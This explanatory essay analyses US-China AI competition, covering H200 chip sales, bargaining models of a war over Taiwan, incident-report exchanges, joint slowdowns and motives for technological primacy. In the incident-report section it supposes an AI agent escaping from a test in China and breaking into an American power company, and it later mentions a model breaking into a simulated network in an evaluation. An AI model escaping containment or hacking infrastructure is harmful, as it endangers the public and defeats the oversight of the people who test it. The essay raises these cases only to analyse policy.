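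A rival can turn a finished model into military power faster than the chips that could train one, because it can copy the model in hours and start using it the same day. Grinberg's reasoning about supply chains implies that giving China a model that is good at hacking would be more dangerous than selling it the chips to train a similar one.

Whether the United States should worry depends on the kind of war. As in the earlier calculations, even a small chance of nuclear retaliation would deter an attack on the American homeland, however much the chips helped China's army.

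A limited war is different. Suppose taking Taiwan would be worth 100 to China, and an attack would have a 35% chance of success and cost China 40. China would not attack, because its expected gain would be only 35. It would attack if American chips raised its chance of success by more than 5 percentage points, which they might do by helping hackers disable air defences in the first hours. But if the war would cost China 60, the chips would have to add more than 25 points. So the sale is a good reason for fear only if China is already close to attacking, or if the chips would greatly improve its chances.

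### Exchanging incident reports and safety methods

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the new channel or what each side would tell the other. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the negotiators had kept chip controls out of the discussion.

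Bessent gave more detail in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not mention this.

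Incident reports offer both sides roughly the same benefit. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in China and breaks into an American power company. If Beijing reports it promptly, Washington is less likely to mistake the break-in for an attack. If such a mistake had a 0.1% chance each year of starting a war in which each side lost 1,000, and reports halved that chance, each side would gain 0.5 a year. A report might reveal some of what the model can do, but little that the other side could turn into weapons.

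The benefit depends on both sides interpreting a report the same way. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries still lack shared criteria for reporting an incident and a common understanding of how to respond. One side could still misread a technical failure as an attack.

A state could also attack deliberately and report the attack as an accident. If the victim waited for an explanation before disconnecting the affected networks, the report would give the attacker an advantage. The victim can avoid this by defending its networks the same way whether or not it receives a report, and using the report only to decide whether to retaliate.

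Safety methods are easier to convert to military use than incident reports, because an army also wants AI that reliably does what it is told. If a military operation has ten steps and an AI system performs each correctly 90% of the time, the whole operation succeeds 35% of the time. A safety method that raised the reliability of each step to 99% would raise the operation's success rate to 90%. The country with less reliable systems would gain most from it, and might be able to use it without new chips or weapons.

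Tests can be sensitive too, because a realistic test of hacking ability may contain software flaws that exist in real networks. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a tool that finds more flaws can make both sides more vulnerable even if they share it equally.

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. The two countries could, for example, compare how long they test a model before its release and who must approve the release, without sharing the training methods that make the model more obedient. This would let both countries avoid some accidents without giving either much military help.

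According to Bessent, Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

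The main danger is cheating. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. A country that kept the agreement while its rival broke it might therefore react too slowly. But requiring a human to approve a major operation creates little disadvantage, because such operations usually take far longer to prepare than to approve. The disadvantage would be much greater if the rule covered every shot an air-defence system fires at incoming drones.

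### Slowing down together

The terms of a slowdown determine who would gain more from it. Suppose the United States is one year ahead of China. If both countries stopped training more powerful models for a year, the United States would still be one year ahead at the end. If they instead capped models at a level that American ones had already reached, China could catch up within a year. Even an equal pause would favour China if it applied only to training, because China could use the time to improve its chips.

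The United States might refuse an AI limit that let China catch up, even if it fully trusted China to comply. It would refuse because it feared the strength China would gain while complying, and Powell's model explains this fear.

Either China or the United States might also cheat. The gain from cheating depends on how soon the other side notices and how soon it can resume its own work. If the United States took three months to notice and two months to resume, China would gain five months. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, Chinese models could by then complete tasks about twice as long as before. The advantage would make refusal rational only if China could use it before the United States caught up and it were large enough to make a war worthwhile.

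A slowdown can also help the country in the lead, because a large lead gives its rival a reason to attack early. In the earlier sabotage example, a leader expected to reach a 95% chance of winning provokes sabotage and ends with 51 on average. If an agreement held the leader's chance to 75%, the rival would wait and the leader would end with 55. But if the rival could neither sabotage the leader's work nor attack in time, the leader would do better to race ahead and end with 75.

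Neither president has offered such a deal. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. In Shenzhen, he told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules.

Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November for Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development. A US-only pause would differ from a joint slowdown because China would be free to catch up with or overtake the United States.

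### Military use, economic interest and primacy

American officials give several kinds of reasons for their AI policy. The 2022 controls referred partly to military use. Bessent also argues on security grounds that a technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using in cyberattacks.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the H200 sales partly on economic grounds, saying they would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Huang called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", Technopolis News reports in *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

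Other statements treat the lead itself as the goal. Gonzalez (2026) reports in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* that Bessent said "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump suggested that exporting advanced chips had been "destructive" because it let other countries catch up, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24 in *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. Both remarks are compatible with military fear, but neither shows that it is the reason for wanting the lead.

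Chinese officials combine motives too. When the United States tightened its rules in November, China's commerce ministry promised to protect "national sovereignty, security, and development interests", according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Beijing restricted H200 imports, giving up computing power now to depend less on a supplier that could cut it off later. The restriction could be a military precaution, since China could not expect to keep buying American chips during a war with the United States. It could also be ordinary support for Chinese chipmakers.

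The terms of the American sales suggest more than one motive. Checks on buyers make sense for a government that fears military use. The cap, which limits China to at most half as many chips as American customers get, directly limits China's relative gain, whatever the chips are used for. The tariff raises revenue but does not make the chips less useful to an army.

Trump told Fox News that the United States might allow sales of Blackwell, a newer Nvidia chip, in two or three years, once it was no longer the most advanced. A Blackwell chip will do the same calculations then as now, so he seems to care mainly about staying ahead. But a government that feared attack might reason the same way, because an older chip is less of a threat to an army that has better ones.

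### Whether an AI lead could threaten a nuclear power

CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen, argues that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat to the United States, because American nuclear weapons deter an attack. On this view, gaps between the United States and a rival matter only if they are large enough to undermine American security. The paper recommends a strategy of restraint, with fewer military commitments abroad and more investment in the American economy.

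Lonergan and Jensen's account of nuclear deterrence agrees with Powell's argument about wars that cost too much to fight. But they focus on whether China could threaten the American homeland. If the United States also intends to defend Taiwan, it has to consider whether AI could make a limited war worthwhile for China. Someone who accepts their account but wants to keep America's commitments in Asia could therefore still oppose selling China chips.

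Lonergan and Jensen also point out that refusing to trade can hurt the country that refuses. China controls 98% of the world's gallium supply and processes 90% of its rare earths, which American industry needs. CNA reports that when the United States extended its export restrictions in September 2025, China responded with broad controls on rare earths, and that both countries later suspended their measures. American weapons also need rare earths, so withholding chips could weaken the American military as well as China's.

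The opposite case is that AI could give one country a decisive advantage. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington research institute, urges the United States to pursue "decisive technical superiority". It argues that near-equality with an uncooperative China would probably weaken the norms governing dangerous uses of AI. It also describes the competition as partly a contest between democracy and autocracy. These are reasons to care about a rival's gain even when nobody expects to benefit from a war.

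*Superintelligence Strategy* raises the more directly military fear of an irresistible lead in weapons. If one side gained such a lead, the case for restraint would lose its main support, because nuclear retaliation might no longer be secure.

Even a small chance that a rival gains a decisive advantage could justify refusing a deal. Suppose the United States would lose 1,000 if China gained such an advantage, and would give up 4 by refusing. Refusal is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that outcome by more than 0.4 percentage points. The decision depends on how much the particular deal changes the chance, not on how likely a decisive advantage is overall.

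This is a weak argument for refusing to sell China the H200. The chip is two generations behind Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, so it is hard to see how selling it could put China decisively ahead of a country that has the best ones. The argument is stronger against a slowdown that American firms obeyed and Chinese firms secretly broke. It also gives China a reason to want an enforceable slowdown, because China is more likely to face a rival with a decisive lead.

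### Common errors

A country may spend only a small part of its gains from AI on its military, so an analyst who treats every gain as a military one will see danger in almost any deal. Suppose AI adds $500 billion a year to China's economy by making its banks, shops and hospitals more efficient. If 2% of that went to the military, China would have an extra $10 billion a year for arms, which could matter but is far less than the whole gain. Washington and Beijing have distinguished between goods in their own dealings, proposing tariff cuts on about $30 billion of non-strategic imports from each other while still arguing about chips.

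The cost of a war includes the damage a rival can do as well as the price of the weapons. When GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network, a typical run cost $168. If a state used a similar model to shut down a rival's power grid, the computing bill would be small compared with the harm it risked, since the rival might respond with sanctions or missiles. Similarly, Lonergan and Jensen expect that replacing soldiers with drones could let the United States cut its defence budget, but that would not reduce the damage China could do in a war.

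Finally, a refusal alone does not show the motive behind it. An observer who saw only that H200s were not reaching China in November 2026 could not tell that Washington wanted to keep its lead, that Beijing wanted to depend less on American suppliers, or that Nvidia had given no reason. Beijing's later behaviour may reveal more about its motive. If it admits American chips once Chinese ones are as good, it was probably protecting its chipmakers while they caught up. If it still bars them from military and government computers but lets shops and banks buy them, the motive is more likely fear of relying on a possible enemy.
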